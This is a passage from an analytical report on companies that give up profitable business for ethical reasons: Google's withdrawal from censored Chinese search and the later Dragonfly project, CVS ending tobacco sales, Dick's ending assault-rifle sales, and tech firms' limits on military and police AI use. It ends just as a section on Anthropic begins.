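In 2010, Google stopped running a censored search engine in mainland China. It had started the service only four years earlier, on terms that made its own executives uncomfortable. Google acted alone, while Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese market leader, kept running theirs. By contrast, PhRMA's members gave up golf outings and theatre tickets together, so none was at a disadvantage to another.

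### The bargain of 2006

Before 2006, people in China could use Google.com, which Google did not censor. The Chinese government filtered banned keywords on the country's main internet connections, according to the OpenNet Initiative, a research group that studied online censorship. This filtering made the site work badly. In *Google in China*, a post on the company's blog, McLaughlin (2006) wrote that Google.com appeared to be down about 10 percent of the time and that Google News was never available.

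In January 2006 Google launched google.cn, a faster and more reliable site for mainland users, and in return agreed to remove banned results itself. It promised to tell users when it had removed results, and it kept Gmail and its blogging service off the site until it could offer them without endangering users' privacy. *Google.cn Filtering* (Nart, 2006) found that the site left out BBC News, Human Rights Watch and every page on Geocities, a free web host, much as Chinese search engines did.

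McLaughlin, a lawyer at Google, admitted that filtering compromised the company's mission, but argued that offering no search to a fifth of the world's population would compromise it far more. Google also said it would "not hesitate to reconsider" if it could not achieve its aims in China. This conditional pledge was about as vague as DuPont's. Google itself would judge whether the condition had been met, and after four years it decided that the condition had been met.

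### From the hacking to the new licence

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network. It disclosed the attack on January 12, 2010, in *A new approach to China*. The hackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, though they had got into only two accounts and had not seen the contents of any emails. Google also found that outsiders had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of other activists, probably by stealing their passwords.

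Google said that because of these attacks and tighter limits on online speech over the previous year, it would no longer censor google.cn, even if that meant closing the site. The Chinese government called the hacking claim "groundless", according to ITPro's *Timeline*.

Officials told Google that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. On March 22, 2010, Google began redirecting google.cn's visitors to its Hong Kong site, where it offered uncensored results in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Google called this "entirely legal" in *A new approach to China: an update* (2010). The government still filtered mainland users' access to the Hong Kong site, so the state was again doing the censoring instead of Google, roughly as it had before 2006.

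Google needed a licence to run any commercial website in China, and its licence was due for renewal on June 30, 2010. Officials found its automatic redirect to the Hong Kong site unacceptable and would not renew the licence while the redirect continued, according to CircleID's *Google license to operate in China renewed* (2010). Google replaced the redirect with a page that visitors had to click to reach the Hong Kong site. *Google compromises to avoid total shut down in China* (Leung, 2010) described this change as an exchange for the licence. On July 9, Google announced that the government had renewed the licence, according to *Google gets Chinese license* (Weintraub, 2010). The compromise added one click for users and did not require Google to censor its search results.

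### What the withdrawal cost

Estimates of Google's share of Chinese search around the time it withdrew range from about 20 percent, in Enders Analysis' *Google.cn shutdown could cost $2-4bn to 2015* (2010), to 35.6 percent, in The Next Web's *Google regains search share in China* (2011). Google did not disclose its revenue from China, but Reuters (2010) reported analysts' guesses of $200 million to $600 million a year. The Washington Times (2010) put the 2009 figure at about $300 million, a little over 1 percent of Google's $23.7 billion in revenue, and noted that Google called its revenue from China "immaterial". At $600 million, China would have accounted for 2.5 percent. DuPont's CFCs and the products 3M abandoned in 2000 had each brought in about 2 percent of their makers' revenue.

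Google kept some of its revenue from China after it closed google.cn. *Google profile in China shrinking* (McDonald, 2011) reports that Analysys International, a research firm in Beijing, estimated Google's 2010 revenue from China at about $409 million, and that a spokeswoman said it had grown since the year before. Much of it came from Chinese exporters such as Alibaba, which advertised on Google's sites abroad to reach foreign customers, and closing google.cn did not affect those advertisements. *Partner Defections, Ongoing Censorship Complicate Google's Plan* (Benton Institute) cites an estimate that such advertisements made up 30 to 40 percent of Google's search revenue from China.

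The market was also growing so fast that Google could earn more from a smaller share. These are Analysys's estimates of each company's share of Chinese search revenue.

| | Google | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | about 30% | 61% |
| End of 2010 | 19.6% | 75.5% |
| End of 2011 | 16.7% | 78.3% |
| End of 2013 | 13.7% | 78.4% |

The market was worth $585 million in the last quarter of 2010, according to *Baidu edges ahead in Chinese online market* (2011). If Google had kept a 30 percent share, it would have taken in about $61 million more that quarter, or roughly $240 million more over a year, which is less than 1 percent of its worldwide revenue.

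Google's lost revenue grew with the Chinese search market. The market was worth 7.15 billion yuan in 2009, according to Benton Institute's *Baidu will take a long, hard look at Google*, and 39.36 billion in 2013, according to China Internet Watch's *China search engine market update Q4 2013*. The latter gives its figure in dollars, but it fits the earlier figures only if it is in yuan. With 30 percent of that market instead of 13.7 percent, Google would have taken in another 6.4 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, in 2013 alone. Enders forecast in July 2010 that leaving would cost Google $2 billion to $4 billion in revenue over 2010–15. That was probably too low if Google could have kept its share.

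Google kept nearly 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit in 2009, so $1 billion in lost revenue would have meant perhaps $300 million in lost profit. Its 13.7 percent share of the 2013 market was worth about $870 million in revenue, twice what it had received from China in 2010. Google's search engine had by then fallen behind four Chinese rivals in traffic, according to The Next Web (2013), but Chinese companies were paying Google to reach people outside China.

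The market kept growing after that. An undated forecast in Statista's *Google Rules The West, Baidu Top In China* puts Chinese search advertising at more than $24 billion, so a tenth of the market would be worth $2.4 billion a year.

Baidu's shares rose by almost 14 percent the day after Google's January announcement, according to Ryan and Halper (2010), in *Google vs China*. Its advertising revenue grew by 78 percent in 2010, to 7.9 billion yuan, while the market for paid search grew by 62.7 percent, WARC reported. If Baidu had grown only as fast as the market, it would have earned about 7.2 billion yuan, so its gain in market share was worth about 0.7 billion yuan ($100 million). Not all of that gain was due to Google's withdrawal, since Baidu had also sent sales executives to 100 Chinese cities that year to win over small advertisers, according to BusinessWeek's *Google Stays in China.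 And Baidu Keeps on Winning*.

### What Google kept in China

Google kept its research staff, advertising sales offices and hundreds of business partners in China. It had contracts with Chinese companies to provide video search, music and maps, and those companies still had to obey the censorship rules. Google had stopped censoring its own search results but was still in some businesses that involved censorship.

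Google withdrew a search engine from mainland China in 2010, but it did not leave the country. It kept 265.com, a popular Chinese web directory it had bought in 2008, which sent visitors' searches to Baidu. By 2018 Google had opened an AI research centre in China, launched several apps there and made a half-billion-dollar investment deal with the online retailer JD.com, according to The China Project's *Leaked docs*. In 2019 a Google vice-president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that the company did "barely any business in China" and then that it had "exited the country" in 2010. *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, points out the contradiction.

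### Why Google withdrew

Most accounts from the time credit the withdrawal to Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who had left the Soviet Union at age six. Brin told The Wall Street Journal that China's censorship and treatment of dissidents reminded him of the "totalitarianism" of his youth, according to the Benton Institute's *Brin Drove Google's Pullback*. He said the government tightened its censorship and interfered more with Google's business after the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and he called the cyberattack only the last straw.

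The attack explains the timing of Google's withdrawal much better than it explains the decision to stop censoring search results. The hackers had attacked Google's corporate network and its users' email. Google had kept Gmail off google.cn from the start, so ending censorship on the search site did nothing to protect anyone's messages. Google also left its research staff in China, although they were probably a greater security risk than a list of banned websites.

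Google's share of Chinese search revenue rose from 15 percent in mid-2006 to more than a third by the end of 2009, according to testimony published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2010). The market itself had grown by 39 percent in a year, so Google had no obvious commercial reason to leave. This counts against the more cynical explanation that Google was losing to Baidu and presented a commercial retreat as a moral one.

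But Google's prospects were worse than these figures suggest. *The Real Lessons from the Google-China Spat* (Pei, 2010) argued that Beijing would never let a foreign company dominate a business as politically sensitive as search, especially at the expense of Baidu, which was easier to control. If so, Google was giving up a permanent and harassed second place. Enders did not expect it to overtake Baidu either. Google therefore gave up less profit than the figures imply, but still some. Ryan and Halper's suggestion that China might one day provide 20 percent of Google's income looks too high, partly because they started from a share of nearly 5 percent when most analysts put it at 1 or 2 percent.

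Investors thought Google was giving something up. *What Google in China shows* (Smalera, 2010) quotes a money manager who complained that Google had walked away from "the largest single growth market in the world". Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, said that a company allowed to operate in China should swallow its pride and follow local laws. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, also wanted to stay, but Page sided with Brin, who wanted to leave. *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end* (Weintraub, 2011) reports that the journalist Ken Auletta later called the decision a turning point in Schmidt's departure from the job.

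Other investors could do little about it because Google had two classes of shares. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2010), lists 243.9 million Class A shares and 74.1 million Class B shares in January 2010. Each Class A share carried one vote and each Class B share ten, so Class B had 75 percent of the votes with 23 percent of the shares. Most Class B shares belonged to Brin, Page and Schmidt. A bidder who planned to restore the censored site could have bought every Class A share and still lost the vote. This removed the takeover threat that Elhauge counts among the main limits on corporate conscience.

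### Dragonfly

Founder control protected the decision from investors but not from Google's own managers. In 2016 Sundar Pichai, chief executive since 2015, and a few other executives began discussing a new censored search engine for China. Engineers started building a prototype, code-named Dragonfly, in early 2017. The Intercept made the project public on August 1, 2018, in *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal*.

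Dragonfly, a phone app, would have gone further than google.cn. It blacklisted thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "Nobel Prize", and would have linked people's searches to their phone numbers and tracked their location. It was to rely on a Chinese partner's data centres, where the authorities could easily have obtained the records. In 2006 Google had withheld Gmail from google.cn to avoid exposing user data in this way.

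The first people to oppose the project were working on it. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, was responsible for its privacy review. His team concluded that Google would find it difficult or impossible in China to resist government demands for data, or even to tell users how their data might be used. In The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), Zunger said that Scott Beaumont, Google's head in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Three other people who had worked on the project supported his account anonymously. Nobody told Zunger when the meeting with senior executives to discuss his report finally took place.

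After the leak, fourteen human rights groups, a bipartisan group of senators and Vice President Mike Pence came out against Dragonfly. Some 1,400 employees signed an internal letter. In November 2018 others signed a public one under their own names, and 407 had done so by the second day, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product*. They wrote that many of them had joined Google partly because of its earlier position on Chinese censorship, so the 2010 withdrawal had helped to recruit some of the employees who now opposed Dragonfly. Staff protests had also recently succeeded in getting Google to promise not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

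An internal dispute over data did the most immediate damage to Dragonfly. Its engineers had been studying what people searched for on 265.com to work out which results they would need to remove. Google's privacy team, whose approval they should have sought, learned of this from the press. The team confronted the project's managers, and the engineers lost access to the data. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reported that by December Google had moved several groups of Dragonfly engineers to projects for other countries.

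Google was slow to say that Dragonfly was over. In December 2018 Pichai told Congress only that there were no plans to launch it "right now". Employees then noticed about 900 changes to the project's code between December and February, according to TechSpot (2019), though Google called the idea that work was continuing "wholly inaccurate speculation". In July 2019 Bhatia told the Senate that Google had "terminated" Dragonfly. When BuzzFeed News asked whether this ruled out a censored search app in future, a spokesperson repeated that Google had no plans for one.

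Dragonfly might not have launched even without the protests. Google needed Beijing's approval, and managers told staff that the main obstacle was the US-China trade war, which had slowed the talks. Brin, the person most responsible for the withdrawal, told employees that he had not known about the project until the press exposed it.

### Whether the withdrawal changed anything

Google has announced no new search engine for mainland China since, and there is no sign of one as of late 2026. Google has kept up its withdrawal on its own for more than sixteen years. No law ever stopped its rivals from doing what it had given up, whereas governments eventually restricted CFCs and PFOS for every producer.

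Microsoft's Bing stayed in China and became the second-largest search engine there. The Egg, a marketing agency, cites figures for November 2025 in which Baidu had 64 percent of the market and Bing had 16 percent. Google and several other search engines together had 4.5 percent. The figures are rough, since the same source had put Bing at 38 percent eleven months earlier.

It is less clear how much credit Google deserves for staying out, because it could not return without permission from the Chinese government, which it had embarrassed. A company that gives up a product can usually start selling it again without such permission. Beijing remains wary of Google's products. When Apple accidentally switched on its AI features in China in March 2026, it soon withdrew them, and DoNews, a Chinese technology site, gave unauthorised use of Google services as one of the reasons.

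The withdrawal does not seem to have reduced censorship in China. Baidu's censored results probably replaced almost all of those Google stopped providing, because users could switch immediately for free and Baidu could answer another million searches at very little expense. Users who went to Google's Hong Kong site instead got results that Google had not censored, but the government's filters could make the site slow.

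Google's example did not spread far. Pei wrote in February 2010 that Google had received practically no solidarity from Western companies. GoDaddy, which registers web addresses, was a partial exception because it stopped handling Chinese addresses after the Chinese government demanded photographs of the people registering them. Pei expected Beijing to tighten its controls in the short term to stop others from following Google. Beijing tightened them in early 2011, although McDonald linked this to the pro-democracy protests in the Middle East.

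In 2006, McLaughlin argued for staying in China, predicting that engagement by companies like Google would help open the country up. Google worked there under the censors' rules for four years, but by its own account the limits on speech were tighter at the end.

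## Retailers that stopped selling tobacco and rifles, 2014 to 2026

Like Google, two American retail chains gave up a business that their rivals kept. The pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014. Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling assault-style rifles in 2018, after an earlier attempt that lasted about a year. Google could not have returned to Chinese search without Beijing's permission, but CVS and Dick's could have resumed sales at any time, so their persistence is better evidence of what keeps a company to its decision.

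### The two decisions

On February 5, 2014, CVS Caremark announced that its more than 7,600 stores would stop selling cigarettes and other tobacco products by October 1. It was the first national pharmacy chain to do so, according to Drug Store News' *CVS Caremark to stop selling tobacco in all store locations*. Chief executive Larry Merlo called tobacco sales "inconsistent with our purpose". The company, by then renamed CVS Health, stopped selling tobacco a month early, on September 3, and began a large advertising campaign urging smokers to quit.

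Dick's first took assault-style rifles out of its stores after December 2012, when a man with an AR-15-style weapon killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. But in 2013 it opened a chain of outdoor shops called Field & Stream and sold such rifles there, Sports Illustrated (2018) reported. By this report's definitions, Dick's had reversed its restraint, which had covered only the stores with its name on them.

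On February 14, 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Dick's found that it had sold him a shotgun the previous November. He did not use that gun in the attack, but Ed Stack, the chief executive, said "it could have been" the one used, according to Retail TouchPoints' *DICK'S Ends Assault Rifle Sales In Wake Of Florida Shootings* (2018). Two weeks after the shooting, Stack announced that all 35 of its Field & Stream stores would stop selling assault-style rifles, and that the company would stop selling high-capacity magazines and would not sell any gun to a customer under 21. Stack, a gun owner, called the decision on rifles permanent in an interview reported in WHYY's *Dick's Sporting Goods ends sale of assault-style rifles, citing Florida shooting*.

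Dick's turned about $5 million worth of unsold rifles into scrap metal instead of returning them to the manufacturers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Stack reasoned that if the company really thought the rifles should be off the street, it had to destroy them.

### What the chains gave up

CVS expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales. Fortune (2016) attributed half of this to tobacco and half to other things smokers bought on the same visit. Pitt Pharmacy, the school where Merlo trained, put the loss at about 3 percent of overall sales, which seems right only as a share of store sales. CVS's other main business, Caremark, manages prescription drug coverage for employers and insurers. Fortune expected Caremark to bring in $121.5 billion in 2016, about sixty times the sales CVS had given up.

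Caremark is also the main reason the decision made commercial sense. Its clients pay to treat smokers' illnesses, so they may well have preferred a manager that did not sell cigarettes. Pitt Pharmacy linked the decision to changes that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, had brought to the pharmacy industry. PBS reported that CVS, which was trying to become a health-care company, told investors it had found opportunities that should offset the lost profit. If that was true, CVS gave up almost no profit overall.

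If the lost sales had earned CVS 15 cents on the dollar, or $300 million a year, and Caremark earned 4 cents on the dollar, Caremark would have needed another $7.5 billion of business a year to make up the difference. That was about 6 percent of its expected revenue in 2016. According to AJMC, CVS reported rising earnings in August 2015, with profits from managing drug coverage making up for the lost tobacco sales. But Caremark might have grown just as fast if the stores had still sold cigarettes, so the earnings don't show that giving up tobacco paid for itself.

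Dick's had no comparable second business. Wahba defended the decision on commercial grounds the day Stack announced it, in *Dick's Bold Move on Assault Rifles Is Also Good Business* (2018). Two weeks later, in *Dick's CEO Says Its Assault Rifle Ban Will Weigh On Sales* (2018), he reported that the company's executives expected it to hurt sales. Dick's estimated that the policy cost it about $150 million in sales in the first year, or 1.7 percent of its revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year* (2019). Hunters had also bought boots, hats and jackets there, and some customers stayed away because they disagreed with the policy.

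Stack later put the lost sales at about $250 million, a figure that Fox Business' *Dick's Sporting Goods destroys $5M of high-powered rifles rather than sell them* repeats. Shooting News Weekly's *Stack* traces it to an interview in October 2019. It may be consistent with the figure of $150 million a year, which would have added up to $250 million in the twenty months between the announcement and that interview. The lost profit was much smaller. If these goods earned 10 cents of profit per dollar of sales, Dick's gave up about $15 million a year.

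The cost to Dick's probably rose in 2020, when people queued at gun shops during the pandemic. John Boch, a gun-rights blogger, makes this point in *Dick's Sporting Goods Admits Decision to Abandon Gun Sales Cost Shareholders $250M* and thinks $250 million is too low.

Dick's shares rose from a little over $30 when Stack made his announcement to about $215 in a later Fox Business listing. The gun policy can explain very little of that rise, since it affected less than 2 percent of sales. But with its shares up about sevenfold, Dick's is under little pressure from investors to win back a few rifle buyers.

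### Rival pharmacies and the law

Walgreens and Rite Aid, the next largest drugstore chains, kept selling cigarettes. According to Fortune (2019), cigarettes brought in little money (about $1.6 billion a year across all US drugstore chains) but attracted customers both companies badly needed. Their non-pharmacy sales at comparable stores had fallen for four straight quarters, while CVS's had risen by 0.5 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence for CVS's decision than it looks, because CVS's 2019 growth was measured from a base that already excluded the smokers' other purchases it lost in 2014.

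In 2019 both rivals raised their minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Congress made 21 the national minimum that December, so within months the law required what the two companies had done voluntarily.

Walgreens also stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019, when teenage vaping was at its peak. It resumed in January 2026, shortly after the private equity firm Sycamore Partners bought the company. The e-cigarette maker Juul said its products were in, or about to reach, around 6,000 of Walgreens' nearly 8,000 stores, according to Bloomberg's *Walgreens Starts Selling Vapes for the First Time Since 2019* (2026). A new owner looking for revenue is an obvious explanation, and it fits Elhauge's argument that takeovers limit corporate conscience. But the supermarket chain Kroger also dropped e-cigarettes in 2019 and resumed selling them in 2023 without a change of owner, as Vaping360's *Walgreens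 Will Sell Vapes Again* reports. Both companies could say that circumstances had changed, since the Food and Drug Administration had authorised some products and fewer teenagers were vaping. Walmart also stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019 and has not resumed.

Companies can also give up tobacco after a change of owner. Lewis Drug, a chain in South Dakota, Iowa and Minnesota, began phasing out all tobacco and nicotine products in April 2026, the year after a hospital group bought it. A spokesman said that managers had been discussing the move for a couple of years and that the purchase was not the reason (Sneve, 2026, *Lewis Drug snuffs out tobacco, nicotine sales at all locations*).

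Gordon, Corelli and colleagues (2026), in *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies*, counted the California pharmacies that held tobacco licences in January 2026. None of CVS's 1,067 pharmacies had one, compared with 358 of Walgreens' 489 and 102 of the 104 at Vons, a supermarket chain. Rite Aid, which had been second only to Walgreens, went bankrupt and had closed all its stores by October 2025. Gordon and colleagues attribute the bankruptcy to opioid lawsuits.

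Some American cities and states ban tobacco sales in pharmacies. San Francisco did so in 2008, six years before CVS stopped selling tobacco voluntarily, and more than 250 American municipalities now have similar rules. Massachusetts adopted a statewide ban in 2018 and New York in 2020. The New York law also covers e-cigarettes and any shop that contains a pharmacy department, according to the New York State Senate's *Sale in pharmacies* (2020). Maine's ban took effect on April 1, 2026, with an exemption for some groceries smaller than 26,000 square feet that lease space to a pharmacy, according to The Maine Wire (2026). In California, a similar bill was still in committee in June 2026, when its author cancelled a hearing, according to CalMatters' *AB 957* (2025).

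CVS's restraint therefore counts as overtaken in three states and many cities, but elsewhere in the country it has survived alone for twelve years.

These laws cost CVS nothing and take sales from Walgreens. Vaping360, which campaigns for vaping, writes that after 2014 CVS became a major donor to anti-smoking groups, which then pressed Walgreens and other pharmacies to stop selling nicotine. CVS may have donated to put its rivals at a disadvantage or because it wanted to reduce smoking.

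### Why neither chain went back

Like DuPont, 3M and Google, both chains had given up a small part of their revenue. Returning to tobacco also became less tempting for CVS every year, as Americans bought fewer cigarettes. Sales fell 14 percent, from 292.7 billion cigarettes in 2012 to 252.7 billion in 2017. A return to tobacco would also have embarrassed CVS in front of the employers and insurers who were now its most important customers.

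Dick's had a growing incentive to sell the rifles again in 2020 but did not. Like Google's founders, Stack was safe from bidders and unhappy investors, because he is the founder's son and his family controls the company through shares with extra votes. But the family had the same control in 2013, when Field & Stream began selling the rifles, so its control left it free to sell them as well as to stop.

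The difference in 2018 was probably how publicly Dick's had committed itself. Stack made gun reform a central part of his job, which brought criticism from the National Rifle Association and Republican lawmakers. Restocking the rifles would have angered customers who approved of the decision and driven some away, while winning back few of those who had already left over it. This was not true of the little-noticed change in 2013.

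Dick's moved further away from guns in 2019, when it removed hunting rifles and ammunition from 125 stores. Boch writes that it has since stopped selling guns at all but a handful of stores. A store that has given the space to other goods would lose those sales if it brought guns back. *How Dick's sporting goods is building a post-gun future* (Wahba, 2019) describes how the company was replacing its gun business. The 2018 pledge did not cover hunting rifles, so Dick's may have withdrawn them more because of what sold well than because of safety.

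Stack has since stepped down as chief executive but still defends the policy. As of late 2026, there is no sign that Dick's has resumed selling assault-style rifles, and federal law still allows its rivals to sell them.

### Where the customers went

Other shops could order more cigarettes from the same manufacturers at the same price, so one would expect them to replace almost all of the sales CVS gave up. CVS's exit could reduce smoking only if people bought fewer cigarettes because going elsewhere was more trouble or because they no longer saw them at the checkout.

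*Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) used data from a panel of households that scanned everything they bought. The researchers grouped 8,952 cigarette-buying households by where they had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling them, then followed the households for a year. A household counted as having stopped buying cigarettes if it bought none for six months.

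| Where the household bought cigarettes | Households | Median packs bought in three months | Share that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 4 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 26 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 10 | 19% |

Customers who bought cigarettes only at CVS tended to be light buyers, who are more likely to go six months without buying cigarettes whatever the shops do. After adjusting for this and for income, education and other differences, Polinski and colleagues found that these customers were 38 percent more likely to stop buying cigarettes than people who bought only elsewhere, with a plausible range of 6 to 81 percent. Households that had bought at both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than those that had never used CVS.

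The researchers also compared households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS with similar households a year earlier, when CVS still sold them. In the earlier group, 17 percent stopped buying cigarettes within six months, compared with 27 percent after the change. So out of every 100 such households, 83 would have kept buying if CVS had not stopped selling cigarettes, and 73 actually did, or about 88 percent of the expected number. The later group had only 94 households, but the comparison suggests that most customers bought their cigarettes elsewhere and that the change led some to stop buying them.

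Polinski and colleagues reported a larger effect across whole states. They compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the retail market with Colorado, Oregon and Washington, where it had no stores. Over eight months, smokers in the 13 states bought about 5 fewer packs each than expected from the earlier trend. That came to 95 million fewer packs, which they calculated as 1 percent of those states' sales.

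The estimated drop of 95 million packs in 13 states is hard to believe. If CVS sold $1 billion of tobacco a year at $6 a pack, it sold about 110 million packs nationwide in eight months. Purchases could have fallen that much only if almost none of its customers went elsewhere, and the household figures show that most did. CVS's advertising may have persuaded some smokers who never shopped there. But purchases did not drop when CVS removed the cigarettes, and the gap opened gradually, so something else in the three comparison states could have caused part of it. The low end of the study's range, 39 million packs, is easier to reconcile with CVS's earlier sales.

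All six researchers worked for CVS, which paid for the study and kept full control of it. When the company published early results in 2015, outside experts disagreed about whether the findings proved anything, Retail Dive reported. In Reuters' *CVS Decision To Stop Selling Cigarettes Changed Customers' Lives*, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher who had no part in the study, called the evidence very strong. The convenience-store association NACS answered in *CVS Claims Smokers Just Quit* (2017) that CVS's exit had helped its members' cigarette sales grow 3.4 percent in 2015.

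Two later studies used government surveys and found smaller effects. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) found that attempts to quit rose by about 2 percent in counties with many CVS stores, compared with counties that had none. The share of smokers who smoked every day did not change. Phillips, Ahern and colleagues (2022), in *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy*, studied 13,814 smokers in metropolitan areas and found no significant effect on the 78 percent who smoked daily. Occasional smokers, who averaged 4 cigarettes on the days they smoked, cut down by about 29 percent where CVS had its largest market share, compared with areas without a CVS.

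Phillips and colleagues suggest that impulse buying explains the difference. Surveys have found that smokers buy between 11 and 30 percent of their cigarettes without planning to, and occasional smokers do this more than others. A daily smoker who finds no cigarettes at CVS will drive to a petrol station, but a smoker who came in only for shampoo may not. Associated Press' *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales* (2014) noted that tobacco companies had relied increasingly on shop displays since the advertising restrictions of earlier decades. CVS took down thousands of these displays, and this may have mattered more than ending its own cigarette sales.

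Hardly anyone buys a rifle on impulse, and a buyer who has decided on an AR-15 can find one at another gun shop. Other shops therefore probably made nearly all the sales Dick's gave up, though nobody seems to have measured this as researchers did for CVS. At $1,000 each, the rifles Dick's destroyed would have numbered about 5,000, and manufacturers could easily replace them. Customers aged 18 to 20 could still buy a rifle elsewhere if state law and the shop allowed it.

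Dick's may have had more influence through other retailers. Fox Business reports that several merchants tightened their rules on gun sales, which would have made it harder for young buyers to find another shop. But most of those retailers were reacting to the same shooting, and some would probably have acted without Dick's example.

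## Limits on military and police uses of AI, 2018 to 2026

Several technology companies have kept selling AI while refusing certain customers or uses, whereas CVS and Dick's gave up a product altogether. Outsiders can check such a limit less easily than they can check whether a store still sells a product, because even the seller often cannot see what a customer does with its software. The customers in these cases were also armies and police forces, which belong to the state that would have to write any binding rule.

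### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war. On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

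Six days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google would decide what those norms were. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care.

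The pledge cost Google little at first. According to internal emails leaked in 2018, its share of the Maven work was worth $15 million over 18 months, though the programme's budget was expected to grow to $250 million a year. Even if Google had received all of that, it would have added less than 0.2 percent to its parent company's 2018 revenue of $137 billion. In October 2018, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

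Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor, and by 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of things it would not do. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use.

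The argument about competition between countries may have been sincere, but Google's commercial rivals had also loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to US defence agencies that November. Google's staff had lost influence too. In April 2024 the company fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Brin and Page still held a majority of shareholder votes, so outside investors could not have forced the change.

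Google soon took on military work. In July 2025 it was one of four AI developers to receive Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, and in December its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. In May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed Google among eight companies that would put AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department's stated aims for these networks include helping "warfighter decision-making", according to a July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

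Google's 2018 principles would have allowed some of this, such as an office assistant for soldiers. But they prohibited weapons work, and its current published principles do not. This restraint lasted less than seven years and counts as reversed.

### Face recognition and the police

Face-recognition software compares a photograph with a database of known faces. In December 2019 a US government laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported that many algorithms produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as many. A false match in police work can lead to a wrongful arrest.

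Three large companies announced limits on face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress on June 8 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. On June 10, Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for one year. The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a federal law governed it.

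None of them gave up much. Smith said that Microsoft was not selling the technology to US police departments at the time, although it had earlier turned down a request from a Californian police agency. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches. If all of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States had paid that much, Amazon would have earned about $1.5 million a year. Big cities would have paid more, and a market might have grown, but Amazon gave up almost no revenue when it suspended sales in 2020, and it avoided a good deal of criticism.

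Most police forces were already buying from specialists, including NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus, which kept selling. Clearview AI, a New York company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, openly offered itself as an alternative to the companies that had withdrawn. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police. The announcements by the three companies that withdrew therefore probably did little to reduce police use of face recognition, though they may have helped campaigners who wanted laws against it.

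Amazon had hoped that its one-year suspension of police use of its facial recognition software would give Congress time to act. Members introduced several bills, starting in June 2020 with one to stop federal agencies from using the technology, but none became law. In May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension until further notice. San Francisco had banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, and other cities and some states have since restricted it, so limits in those places no longer depend on the companies' restraint.

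Microsoft had promised not to sell face recognition to police until Congress regulated it, so it had to keep holding back as long as Congress did nothing. That kind of pledge is harder to evade than DuPont's, which let the company keep making CFCs while the proof of harm was in dispute. But Microsoft wanted rules under which it could sell. It had supported a law in its home state of Washington, passed in March 2020, that let police use face recognition under certain conditions, while civil-liberties groups wanted a ban or a moratorium.

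Microsoft's and Amazon's limits have both lasted, even where no law requires them. In 2024 Microsoft extended its limit to OpenAI's models on its cloud service, which US police departments may not use for face recognition. Amazon has announced no end to its suspension, but the suspension applies only when police compare faces in criminal investigations. It exempts searches for missing people, and Amazon said the suspension did not rule out an FBI project, reported by FedScoop in 2024, that used Rekognition to examine images and video.

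IBM's promise has proved the narrowest. In 2023 it took a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British government that included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and the company still opposed mass surveillance. That distinction would make little difference to a police officer comparing a suspect's photograph with the database.

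### Anthropic's two limits

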